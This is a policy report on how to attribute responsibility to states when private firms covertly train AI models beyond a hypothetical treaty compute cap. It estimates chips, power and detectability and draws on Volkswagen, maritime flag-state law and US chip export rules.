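# Private Firms, Deniability and State Responsibility for Covert AI Training

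## What a cap on AI training asks of states and of firms

A compute cap is an agreed limit on how much computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Governments would adopt the cap by treaty, and a treaty binds governments, but companies do most of the training. A company that wants to exceed the cap has reason to hide the work, and its government may later claim that it did not know. No cap is in force as of December 2026, so the evidence on how to decide who is responsible for a violation comes from related fields: the international law of state responsibility, the smuggling of AI chips, the spread of nuclear and biological weapons, and illegal fishing.

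### Training runs, chips and FLOP

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine what output it produces from a given input. Training is the computation that sets these parameters. A computer runs examples through the model, measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. One complete computation of this kind is called a training run. Developers usually start with a long run on a large amount of text and other data (pre-training), then adjust the result in shorter runs (post-training). Using the finished model does not change its parameters, so a cap on training does not restrict ordinary use.

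The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second and is commonly compared with that of the H100, a specialised AI chip from the US company Nvidia that can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. An "H100-equivalent" is that much capacity in chips of any make. One H100 at full speed would take about 32 years to perform 10^24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), so developers link thousands of chips together in data centres, which supply the power, cooling and fast connections. Developers don't need to own the chips or the data centres, because cloud companies rent out computing capacity. The customer can be in another country, an arrangement known as remote access.

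### Where the talks stand

The closest governments have come to the subject is a dialogue between the United States and China. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two sides announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a round of talks for November, although Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs. The talks cover topics such as how each side tests advanced models before release. They include no commitment to slow development, as ChinaTechNews.com (2026) noted in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

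Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent singled out an agreement that covers the use of AI in war but not its training (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Pressure for a limit is considerable outside the talks. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. By September 2026 fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, still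 thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely and saw an opening only for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Proposals are therefore the only source for what a cap would demand.

### A model text

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is an article-by-article draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. They concede that the political will for it does not exist and that their numbers are best guesses. The draft is useful even to readers who do not share their view of the danger, because it is specific enough to judge whether a given act would violate it.

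| Limit in the draft | What it covers | What the draft requires |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Any training run | The state reports the run in advance, and US and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| 10^23 FLOP | Further training of an existing model | A ban above this size |
| 10^24 FLOP | Any training run | A ban above this size |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Chips in one place or linked together | The state ensures that larger clusters stand at declared, monitored sites |

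The ban would rule out training runs as large as some already completed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues would rather have limited what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit computation as a proxy.

The amount of computation used in training becomes a less accurate proxy for a model's ability over time. The draft relies on an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. After two years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would therefore produce a model that once required nine times as much computation. For this reason, the draft lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately where delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after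 thirty days unless the governing council approves it. Anyone judging a violation must therefore first establish which threshold was in force on the day.

The limit on clusters supports the limit on training. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and would need roughly two years to reach the ban at 10^24. A firm that wants to train faster needs far more chips, which inspectors can count. The definition of a cluster is broad for the same reason. It covers chips that share a site, chips with fast links between them and chips networked to work on one task, so splitting a single job across several small rooms gives a firm no legal advantage.

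An Executive Council heads the structure and acts by consensus. Its only members at first are the United States and China. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body keeps the registers and coordinates monitoring. The Council also approves challenge inspections, which are inspections of a site on suspicion. As that article is written, either government could block an inspection of its own territory, which is awkward because the treaty's most likely violators are American and Chinese firms.

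The duties fall on every member state. Within 120 days, each must find the large clusters in its jurisdiction, move them to declared sites and hand over a register with locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It must update that register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before chips change hands or cross a border. For chips below the cluster limit, a state need only make "reasonable efforts" to notice when someone is buying them up and combining them. If a state discovers a training run above the thresholds, it must report and halt it.

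In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which had earlier published the forecast *AI 2027*, released a different proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*. It is a scenario, presented as a recommendation and not a prediction, in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scher and colleagues would restrict both computation and research, whereas Plan A, according to readers discussing the announcement, lets computing capacity grow and holds back algorithms. One participant in that discussion said the two governments could probably run covert projects with more computation and knowledge than any outsider, a difficulty that applies to both proposals.

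Any such scheme must also specify who polices the firms. Under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors must be on site and sign off before a run above 10^22 FLOP may start, so a run of that size without their signatures is clearly a violation. A lighter treaty would have each government regulate its own firms and let the other governments verify the results. This would offend national pride less and expose fewer trade secrets. But it would also make the national regulator the main source of evidence about its own companies, so other governments would find it harder to disprove a government's claim that it saw nothing.

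### Why a company cannot withdraw

A treaty is an agreement between states (or, in some cases, international organisations), so a company cannot sign one, and an ordinary treaty imposes no duties on it directly. The draft by Scher and colleagues covers firms only indirectly, by having each state agree "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to train above the limits. The state then has to turn that promise into national law. The United States did so for chemical weapons with an implementing act in 1998, and it amended its Clean Air Act after joining the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances.

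A state that regrets an arms treaty can often leave it lawfully. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A company can't withdraw in this way because its obligation comes from domestic law, which binds it until the government changes that law. It can lobby or go to court, but it must comply in the meantime. Its closest equivalent to withdrawal is moving to a country outside the treaty, which the draft tries to prevent by denying such countries the chips.

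A firm that intends to exceed the cap can hide the run without relocating. It might keep a cluster at an undeclared site, or disguise a forbidden run as permitted work at a declared one. The draft expressly forbids splitting up a cluster to stay under the limit and rotating small batches of chips among sites to evade monitoring, presumably because its drafters expected firms to try both.

The firm can instead move the work abroad, by shipping chips or renting capacity there. This already worries governments that have no cap. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, AsiaOne reported.

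A firm can also use intermediaries, so that another company's name is on the purchase order and the lease. It could combine all of these methods, and a careful firm probably would.

Arms-control specialists distinguish sneakout, which means secretly breaking a limit while staying in the treaty, from breakout, which means breaking it openly or after leaving. (Scher and colleagues use "breakout" a little differently, for an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone can stop it.) A state can choose either, but a firm in a member state is in practice limited to sneakout, because the police would act against an open violation unless the government had decided to allow it. The distinction matters for responsibility because breakout by a state leaves little doubt about who did it. When a firm sneaks out, other governments may find the computers and identify the company, but the state's foreign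 ministry can deny all knowledge.

### How a state can be responsible

A state can be responsible for a hidden training run in two ways. Under the draft's article on training, every member promises not to conduct runs above the thresholds and not to permit others to conduct them. If the firm was in fact acting for the state, the law may attribute the run to the state, treating it as the state's own act, and the state has then broken the first promise. If the firm acted for itself, the state may still have failed in its duty of due diligence, which requires reasonable measures against the violation. The state is then responsible for its own failure, while the training remains the firm's act.

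A government can also do everything that a treaty reasonably asks and still be deceived by a firm. The firm then faces prosecution at home, but no state has necessarily done wrong. A government's claim that this happened will sometimes be true, but governments with something to hide will make the same claim.

The draft uses the word "jurisdiction" but does not include it in its list of twenty definitions. This adds a complication, because a company may have its headquarters in one state (the home state) and its computers in another (the host state), and both have some claim to regulate it.

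### A case to test the rules on

Suppose a treaty with the draft's thresholds is in force and states A, B and C have all joined it. A company in state B buys 2,000 H100-equivalents for an AI firm headquartered in state A. The firm then uses them in a data centre in state C to train a model with 10^25 FLOP.

The cluster is 125 times the treaty's limit outside declared sites, and the training run is ten times the threshold for the ban. Nobody has declared the chips or reported the run. It is not yet known who owns the company in B, who paid for the chips, or whether any official in the three states knew what the firm was doing.

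## Estimating what a firm must hide and who would notice

The size of a hidden training run matters because it determines who could have seen it. A government that says it missed 100,000 chips is making a very different claim from one that says it missed a few rooms of servers. Lawyers use the term "constructive knowledge" for what a state should have known, given its information and means. Any argument about constructive knowledge has to start with an estimate of how much the firm had to hide.

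### Time and power

The length of a training run depends on its total computation, the number of chips and how well the developer uses them:

time in seconds = FLOP / (chips × 9.89 × 10^14 × utilisation)

The large constant is the top speed of an H100. Utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieves, which is always below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, which is realistic for a competent developer, the hypothetical run of 10^25 FLOP on 2,000 chips takes about 146 days. It takes 195 days at 30% and 117 days at 50%.

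DeepSeek-V3 offers a rough check. DeepSeek reported training it on 2,048 H800s (a version of the H100 made for export to China) for the equivalent of about 57 days, which implies roughly 30% utilisation on this scale. So the hypothetical cluster is about the size of one a company has already used to train a well-known model.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Its share of the servers, network and cooling roughly doubles that, to about 1.5 kilowatts.

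| Chips | Computation | Time at 40% utilisation | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10^24 FLOP | about 5 years | about 24 kilowatts |
| 2,000 | 10^25 FLOP | 146 days | about 3 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 10^25 FLOP | 3 days | about 150 megawatts |

The first row is the draft treaty's limit on undeclared clusters.

Three megawatts is roughly what 2,500 American homes use. The local utility would know the customer's name and monthly consumption, but a factory or a large hospital can draw as much, so the utility couldn't tell from the bill that the customer was training AI. A national grid operator probably wouldn't notice a load that size, and an energy ministry almost certainly wouldn't. A site drawing 150 megawatts needs a high-voltage connection and usually a technical study by the grid operator, so the ministry would normally know that the site exists, though it might still not know what the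 chips were doing.

Foreign governments face a similar limit. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, governments can use satellite images and intelligence to track the broad outlines of another state's investment in computing and power, but they cannot reliably learn what the computers are used for.

Power use is also a weaker clue if the firm divides the work among several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together do a large training run. They recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and inspectors can watch that supply chain.

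### Who else holds evidence

Chip sellers hold the earliest record because they have to invoice the purchase. At $30,000 each, 2,000 H100s cost $60 million. In the hypothetical case, however, the invoice names the company in state B, not the AI firm in state A. If the chips are smuggled, the sellers' records don't show who ends up with them.

The operator of the data centre in state C knows who pays the rent, how many chips the customer has and how heavily they are used. It usually doesn't inspect the customer's code. An operator that sees 2,000 chips running near capacity for five months has reason to ask about them, but may have a commercial reason not to.

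Investors and financial auditors can see what a firm spends. The run uses about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed when it estimated the cost of its own training. That would stand out in a start-up's accounts, but an auditor could easily take it for ordinary research spending at a large AI developer.

Technical auditors would see more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place outside evaluators in the company, with access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. But access doesn't guarantee that anyone else learns what the auditors saw. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the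 evaluators found most informative about how far AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic said it did this because the material could help competitors. A treaty would need a confidential channel from such auditors to its inspectors, because a company could otherwise give the same reason for keeping a violation out of the auditors' reports.

Companies could also log every job on their chips, as Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They argue that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. For a company with 100,000 chips, 6% is 6,000 chips, three times the hypothetical cluster.

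All of this assumes that the authorities are watching the right companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that adding the AI laboratories of Google and Meta probably still leaves the total under half, so a regulator that monitored only these five developers would probably miss most of the capacity.

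### A firm's secrets and a state's

The people who run the cluster are the most likely source of a leak, and a firm has much less power than a state to keep them quiet. A firm can make its staff sign confidentiality agreements and can dismiss or sue them, but many countries protect employees who report a crime, and staff can leave for a competitor. The firm must also answer tax inspectors and police officers with a warrant.

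A state can classify the project and imprison anyone who talks about it. It can tell customs officers and utilities to keep quiet, and it can turn inspectors away at the border. When customs records disappear or a public utility refuses to answer questions, the firm probably did not arrange that alone.

This suggests that a firm can deceive a government that isn't looking, perhaps for years, but would struggle to deceive one that uses its ordinary powers. A run is also far easier to conceal if a dozen loyal engineers can manage it than if it needs several hundred.

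### What inspectors could learn about an undeclared site

In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues say inspectors must check both that declared work is what the company says it is and that nobody is doing undeclared work, whether at a known site or a hidden one. A violator will choose whichever route is least likely to be discovered, so even excellent monitoring of declared data centres achieves little if hidden ones are easy to run.

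The paper describes six "layers" of verification, each meant to be capable of working on its own:

| Layer | How it works | What it would show about an undeclared site |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign records of the work they do | The records alone would not reveal the site, but chips that refuse unlicensed work would be useless there |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data that passes between chips | Nothing directly, because taps sit at known sites; accompanying checks on where chips go would show that some are missing |
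| Analogue sensors | Instruments compare power use and similar signals with the declared work | Nothing directly; sealed server cases that block forbidden work could make diverted machines useless |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Potentially the location, the purpose and who gave the orders |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Signs that a site exists, if staff cannot lie convincingly |
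| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted communications | Potentially the location and the people behind it, but other states may be unable to check the evidence |

Most of the technical verification methods are not ready. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken security features built by leading chip companies, and replacing 4 million existing H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Methods that rely on people need the least preparation. If a treaty were signed soon, evidence of a hidden site would therefore come mostly from insiders, intelligence agencies and records of chip sales.

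Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for training runs that use thousands of chips over several months. The hypothetical run only just reaches that scale. The draft treaty's limit of 16 chips is far below it, and a state that failed to find a cluster of 50 chips would have a much better excuse than one that failed to find 5,000.

These estimates also suggest a way to assign blame. A cloud company or host government can reasonably be expected to notice a violation on its own premises or territory before international inspectors do, and to report it. If it reports the violation, suspicion falls on the party it names. Otherwise, it becomes a suspect itself. This inference is fairly strong for a 150-megawatt site. At 3 megawatts, a government's silence may simply mean that no official knew, but the cloud company would still need to explain why it didn't report the violation.

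### Why outside estimates go wrong

If inspectors find a finished model but no records, they have to estimate how much computation produced it. Outsiders already do this for commercial models, and they have made large errors. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that were the most capable of their time. Public estimates had typically been too high.

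Replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, the outside estimator Vladimir Nesov explained where he might have gone wrong. He had guessed that an earlier series of Claude models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, working partly from Anthropic's prices and likely profit margins. To fit the new information, he lowered his assumptions about model size, training data per parameter and how efficiently the chips ran. He also reconsidered the numerical precision of the arithmetic. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the chip time needed for a given total depends on the precision used. He revised his guess to about 25,000 H100s' worth of computing, half the earlier figure.

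Working backwards from what a model can do is no more reliable, because later training adds ability that pre-training measures don't capture. Three successive Claude models scored practically the same on a standard measure of pre-training, but their scores on a broad index of ability rose from 130 to 140.5, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article.

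Anyone judging a violation should therefore allow for the possibility that an outside estimate is several times too high or too low. If the estimate is 10^25 FLOP, the true figure would exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 even if it were only a quarter as large. With an estimate of 2 × 10^24, the same error would put the true figure below the limit, so the estimate would need support from chip records or witnesses.

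### How fast the hidden run shrinks

The draft treaty assumes a threefold annual efficiency gain from better algorithms, but Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability and used it to estimate how fast efficiency was improving. The sixfold rate is uncertain because it is higher than earlier estimates and, as they acknowledge, a single number can't fully capture ability.

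If it holds, a model that needs 10^25 FLOP today will need 10^25 / 6^t after t years:

| Years from now | FLOP needed | Time on 2,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 146 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 146 days | 2,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 24 days | 333 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4 days | 56 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 16 hours | 9 |

The run would drop below the ban's threshold after about 15 months. After three years, it would need only nine chips. That is under the draft's limit on undeclared clusters, and the chips would draw about as much power as a few large kitchen ovens. At the threefold rate, the same run would still need 74 chips after three years. Either way, a government's claim that it saw nothing becomes easier to believe each year, unless the treaty lowers its thresholds and states track much smaller quantities of chips.

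Anthropic's disclosure adds to the concern. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay among the leaders without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. In the LessWrong thread, one participant concluded that covert projects would be easier than *Plan A* assumed and that a pause could not last as long. Nesov was less sure, because it depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities require. He guessed that matching one of Anthropic's strongest models would still take about 10^26 FLOP, even with the newest methods. A run that size would take 2,000 chips four years or 10,000 chips almost ten months, and the larger cluster would draw about 15 megawatts. For now, hiding a frontier run is a much bigger undertaking than hiding one that merely exceeds the draft's cap.

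### How Volkswagen deceived its regulator

The Volkswagen case shows that a company can hide a large violation from its own government. From 2008 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The emissions controls worked fully during the tests, but on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide, including about 2.4 million in Germany.

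Regulators in the United States, which had roughly 600,000 of the cars, exposed the Volkswagen diesel fraud that Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority had missed. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads, expecting to show that the cars were clean. The engineers published their results in 2014. When Californian and federal regulators pressed Volkswagen for an explanation, the company blamed technical faults for more than a year before admitting the fraud in September 2015.

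German environmental campaigners accused the authority of being too close to the car industry. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that member states had failed to enforce the ban on such software, even though the EU's own research centre had published road tests years earlier showing emissions far above the laboratory figures. The European Commission had already opened proceedings against Germany, among others, for not penalising Volkswagen.

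The Volkswagen case is an imperfect comparison for AI training because anyone could buy a car and measure its exhaust, whereas outsiders cannot test a model that a firm keeps to itself. But a training run of 10^25 FLOP is physically harder to hide, since it needs chips, a building and megawatts of power, while Volkswagen's fraud needed only software. Volkswagen deceived the German authority, but the authority also did not follow up on published warnings. A government accused of overlooking a training run could similarly be asked why it did not follow up on a utility's records or a chip seller's invoices.

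## Finding the responsible state when training moves abroad

Germany could hardly deny that it was supposed to supervise Volkswagen, a German company whose cars a German authority had approved. The hypothetical training run is harder to assign to one state. The AI firm is in state A, the buyer in state B and the computers in state C, so each government can claim that another was better placed to stop the run. To judge those claims, an investigator needs to know what connects the run to each state and what power each connection gives that state.

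### Five links between a run and a state

| Link | Duty it can support | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips stand (host state) | Register large clusters, inspect them, stop a forbidden run | The host may see chips and power use but not the real customer |
| Where the company that buys or rents the chips is registered | Keep company records, check large purchases, report transfers | A firm can set up a new company in days |
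| Where the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the group, has its headquarters (home state) | Forbid the whole group to exceed the cap anywhere, add up its computation, punish its managers | A headquarters can move, at least on paper |
| Who owns it | Punish the beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control the company) and seize their profits | Owners can hide behind other companies |
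| Where the remote user sits | Question and punish the people who start the run | Engineers can travel or disguise their location |

The host state has the most direct power, because its police can enter the building and its officials can cut the electricity. A home state may forbid its companies from doing something anywhere in the world, but it can't send police into another country without that country's consent. State C could have halted the run the day it found out, while State A would have had to order the firm to stop and threaten action against its managers and bank accounts at home.

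But a host sees only the computation on its own territory. If a firm trains one model in several countries, the amount in each may be below the cap. The home state can demand the whole group's accounts, so it is the government most likely to be able to work out the total.

The links through headquarters and owners also have a weaker legal basis. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgians who owned most of a Canadian company. The International Court of Justice ruled that the right to bring such a claim normally belongs to the state where the company is incorporated and has its registered office. The case concerned which state may protect a company rather than which state must control it, but treaty drafters who want to cover parent companies and owners would still be unwise to rely on general law.

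### How flags of convenience work

Shipping has had a version of this problem for about a century. A ship has the nationality of the state that registers it, known as the flag state, and on the high seas it is normally subject to that state's jurisdiction alone. An owner who dislikes the rules at home can register the ship elsewhere for a fee. Some of these registries are run largely from outside the country whose flag they sell. A company in Virginia runs Liberia's, and landlocked Mongolia has offered its flag through an office in Singapore. Most ships under such flags carry lawful cargo, and some of the registries are strict, but a fishing company that wants to break the rules will look for a lax one.

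Article 91 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea lets each state set its own conditions for registering ships. It adds that "there must exist a genuine link between the State and the ship", but the convention doesn't define the link. A 1986 treaty that would have defined it never came into force. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) ruled, in a case about the tanker *Saiga*, that the genuine link is meant to make flag states carry out their duties, and that other states can't treat a registration as invalid because the link is weak.

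Article 94 requires the flag state to keep a register of its ships, exercise effective jurisdiction and control over them, and apply its law to the captain and crew. Another state with clear grounds to believe that these duties have not been met can report the facts to the flag state, which must then investigate.

Operators of illegal fishing vessels seem to favour states with lax oversight. Galaz, Crona and colleagues (2018), in *Tax havens and global environmental degradation*, found that 70% of the vessels known for illegal, unreported or unregulated fishing were flying or had flown the flag of a tax haven, although tax havens accounted for only 4% of all registered fishing vessels. Massive Science's *How shadowy tax havens skirt conservation efforts*, a popular account of the research, names Belize and Panama as the main havens.

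The gap between 70% and 4% overstates the difference, because the larger figure covers a vessel's whole history and the smaller one only its current flag. A ship that has changed flag eight times has had eight chances to pass through a tax haven. The figures also cover only vessels that were caught or identified. Even so, these limitations alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap, which suggests that a known offender's past registrations are worth checking.

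### What the sea tribunal decided in 2015

In Case 21, seven West African states asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) what flag states owe them when foreign vessels fish illegally in their exclusive economic zones. These zones extend up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, and the coastal state controls fishing in them. Most fish stocks in the region were already fully exploited or worse (Stephens 2015, *ITLOS Advisory Opinion*). An advisory opinion isn't binding, but governments and courts give it considerable weight.

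ITLOS (2015) held that the coastal state has the primary responsibility for preventing illegal fishing in its zone, but that other states keep their own obligations. So several states can each fail to meet their obligations over the same fishing trip.

The tribunal held that a private vessel's violation is not in itself an act of the flag state, which is liable only if it failed in its own duty of due diligence. Drawing on a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, the judges treated this duty as an obligation of conduct, meaning that the state must make adequate efforts but need not prevent every violation. A flag state that has taken "all necessary and appropriate measures" is not liable even if its ships fish illegally. The number of violations doesn't settle liability, because a single illegal trip can reveal a failure by the state while a series of them might not.

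ITLOS also specified some of a flag state's duties. The state must have ways to monitor its vessels and enforce the rules, and its penalties must be large enough to deter violations and take away the profit from them. When a coastal state reports a suspected violation, the flag state must investigate, act if appropriate and tell the coastal state what it did.

Most of this carries over to AI. State C resembles the coastal state, since the training takes place where State C has authority. The standard for penalties would be demanding. Renting the chips for the hypothetical run costs about $14 million, and a fine of that size would do little to deter a firm that expects to earn hundreds of millions from the model.

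State A resembles the flag state less closely, because a home state lacks the exclusive jurisdiction over its companies abroad that a flag state has over its ships on the high seas. But the tribunal also held that states must ensure that their nationals obey the coastal state's fishing rules, which supports a similar duty for a home state whose company trains AI abroad. The tribunal based this holding on a sentence in the convention about "nationals of other States", so a compute treaty would need comparable wording.

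### What other states did about lax flag states

A duty to investigate achieves little if the flag state ignores the report. Other governments therefore put pressure first on the ships and then on the flag states.

Port states can act against the ship itself. Under a 2009 agreement negotiated at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), in force since 2016, a foreign fishing vessel must ask permission before it enters a port and report its identity, fishing licences and catch. If the port state has sufficient proof of illegal fishing, it must keep the vessel out or admit it only for inspection and similar action. It must also bar an offending ship from landing its fish. More than 100 states take part, counting EU members individually.

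Regional fisheries organisations also publish blacklists. Their members are supposed to deny listed vessels port services, fishing licences and new flags.

The EU puts pressure on the flag state itself. Since 2010, imported wild-caught fish has needed a certificate in which the flag state confirms that the catch was legal. If the European Commission thinks a country isn't controlling its fleet, it issues a formal warning, or yellow card, and begins talks on reform. A country that fails to improve can receive a red card, and EU states then refuse fish caught by its vessels. The regulation lists what the Commission must consider, including how the country responded to past violations and how much a developing country can realistically do.

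### Whether the pressure worked

The EU's fishing cards have the best record. Thailand received a yellow card in April 2015. It rewrote its fisheries law, put trackers on its larger vessels and inspected them as they left and entered port, and the European Commission lifted the warning in January 2019. Sri Lanka lost access to the EU market in 2015 and regained it the next year after reforms. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2022 that the cards were useful and had prompted reforms, although checks on imports varied widely among EU members.

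Blacklists alone did less. In 2006 a regional body blacklisted the *Thunder*, which fished illegally for toothfish in the Southern Ocean. The listing identified the ship but didn't give anyone a sufficient reason to stop it. The ship changed its name and flag repeatedly and kept fishing for nine more years, and Interpol thought it had earned more than $60 million in that time. It sank in April 2015, after activists had chased it for 110 days and shortly after Nigeria had removed it from its register. A court in São Tomé and Príncipe convicted the captain and two of his officers.

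Spain tried to punish the owners. In 2016 it fined people and companies linked to other toothfish vessels more than €17 million, using a law that covers Spaniards who profit from illegal fishing by foreign-flagged vessels. Later that year its Supreme Court ended a related criminal case because the fishing took place in international waters, outside Spanish criminal jurisdiction. A home state that wants to punish a firm for training AI abroad needs a law that clearly applies there, passed before the violation.

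Coastal states greatly reduced foreign fishing when they were willing to use force. Indonesia began expelling foreign fishing vessels in late 2014 and sank hundreds that it had seized. Satellite data suggested that foreign fishing in its waters then fell by more than 90%.

Nobody knows whether all of this reduced illegal fishing worldwide. The most widely quoted estimate, 11 to 26 million tonnes a year, relies on data from the early 2000s. Some owners moved to other flags. In 2023 the Commission gave a red card to Cameroon, which had kept registering fishing vessels it did not properly supervise. As of 2025 the EU had never carded China, which has the world's largest distant-water fishing fleet. The system has worked best on medium-sized exporters that need the European market, but a compute treaty's most likely violators would come from the two largest AI powers.

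### Chips in one country, customers in another

A rented data centre abroad is the nearest thing in AI to a flag of convenience. The United States has barred Chinese companies from importing its most advanced chips since 2022. Many reportedly responded by leasing computing power in South-east Asia, where data centres could legally own such chips (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Because the companies can use the chips remotely, the chips don't have to enter China.

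Host states have a lot to gain from this trade. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, worth about S$39 billion. Mustaffa reports that the country has 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. A government could easily overlook one tenant that draws 3 megawatts, and would have a financial reason not to look closely.

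One disputed case involves most of the links. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that a Malaysian company, Speedmatrix, operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology group Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by the Malaysian group YTL. YTL has denied a media report that its data-centre unit helped give Chinese customers access to Nvidia chips (Tanner, *YTL denies report that its data centre gave China access*). If the newspaper's account is right, the landlord, the operator and the chips were all in Malaysia, and the only link to China was the customer.

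### The American rule of November 2026

When training moves abroad, the US government looks to the customer's headquarters rather than the location of the chips. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that since November 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has needed a US licence for advanced chips even if it takes delivery elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, had to restate this requirement in May 2026. A year earlier it had announced that it would not enforce a broader set of chip rules, and Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether Chinese firms had since obtained chips without the required licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

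The older test covered chips that a Chinese-owned firm acquired, but not chips that it rented. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November, is meant to close that gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from those places.

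A data centre that bought its chips for local customers also needs a licence if it later rents them to a Chinese group. Data centres that already served such groups have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. A customer could try to disguise training as this kind of work, since both can run on the same chips.

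The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The hypothetical cluster is 2.6 times that size. But a cluster just under the threshold, running at 40% utilisation, could perform 10^24 FLOP in under six weeks, so a customer could do the amount of training the draft treaty bans without needing an American licence. BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that are networked to work as one, but a customer might still rent smaller amounts from unconnected providers.

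Under the rule's separate test based on location, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. The requirement doesn't apply to companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent if the exporter files reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

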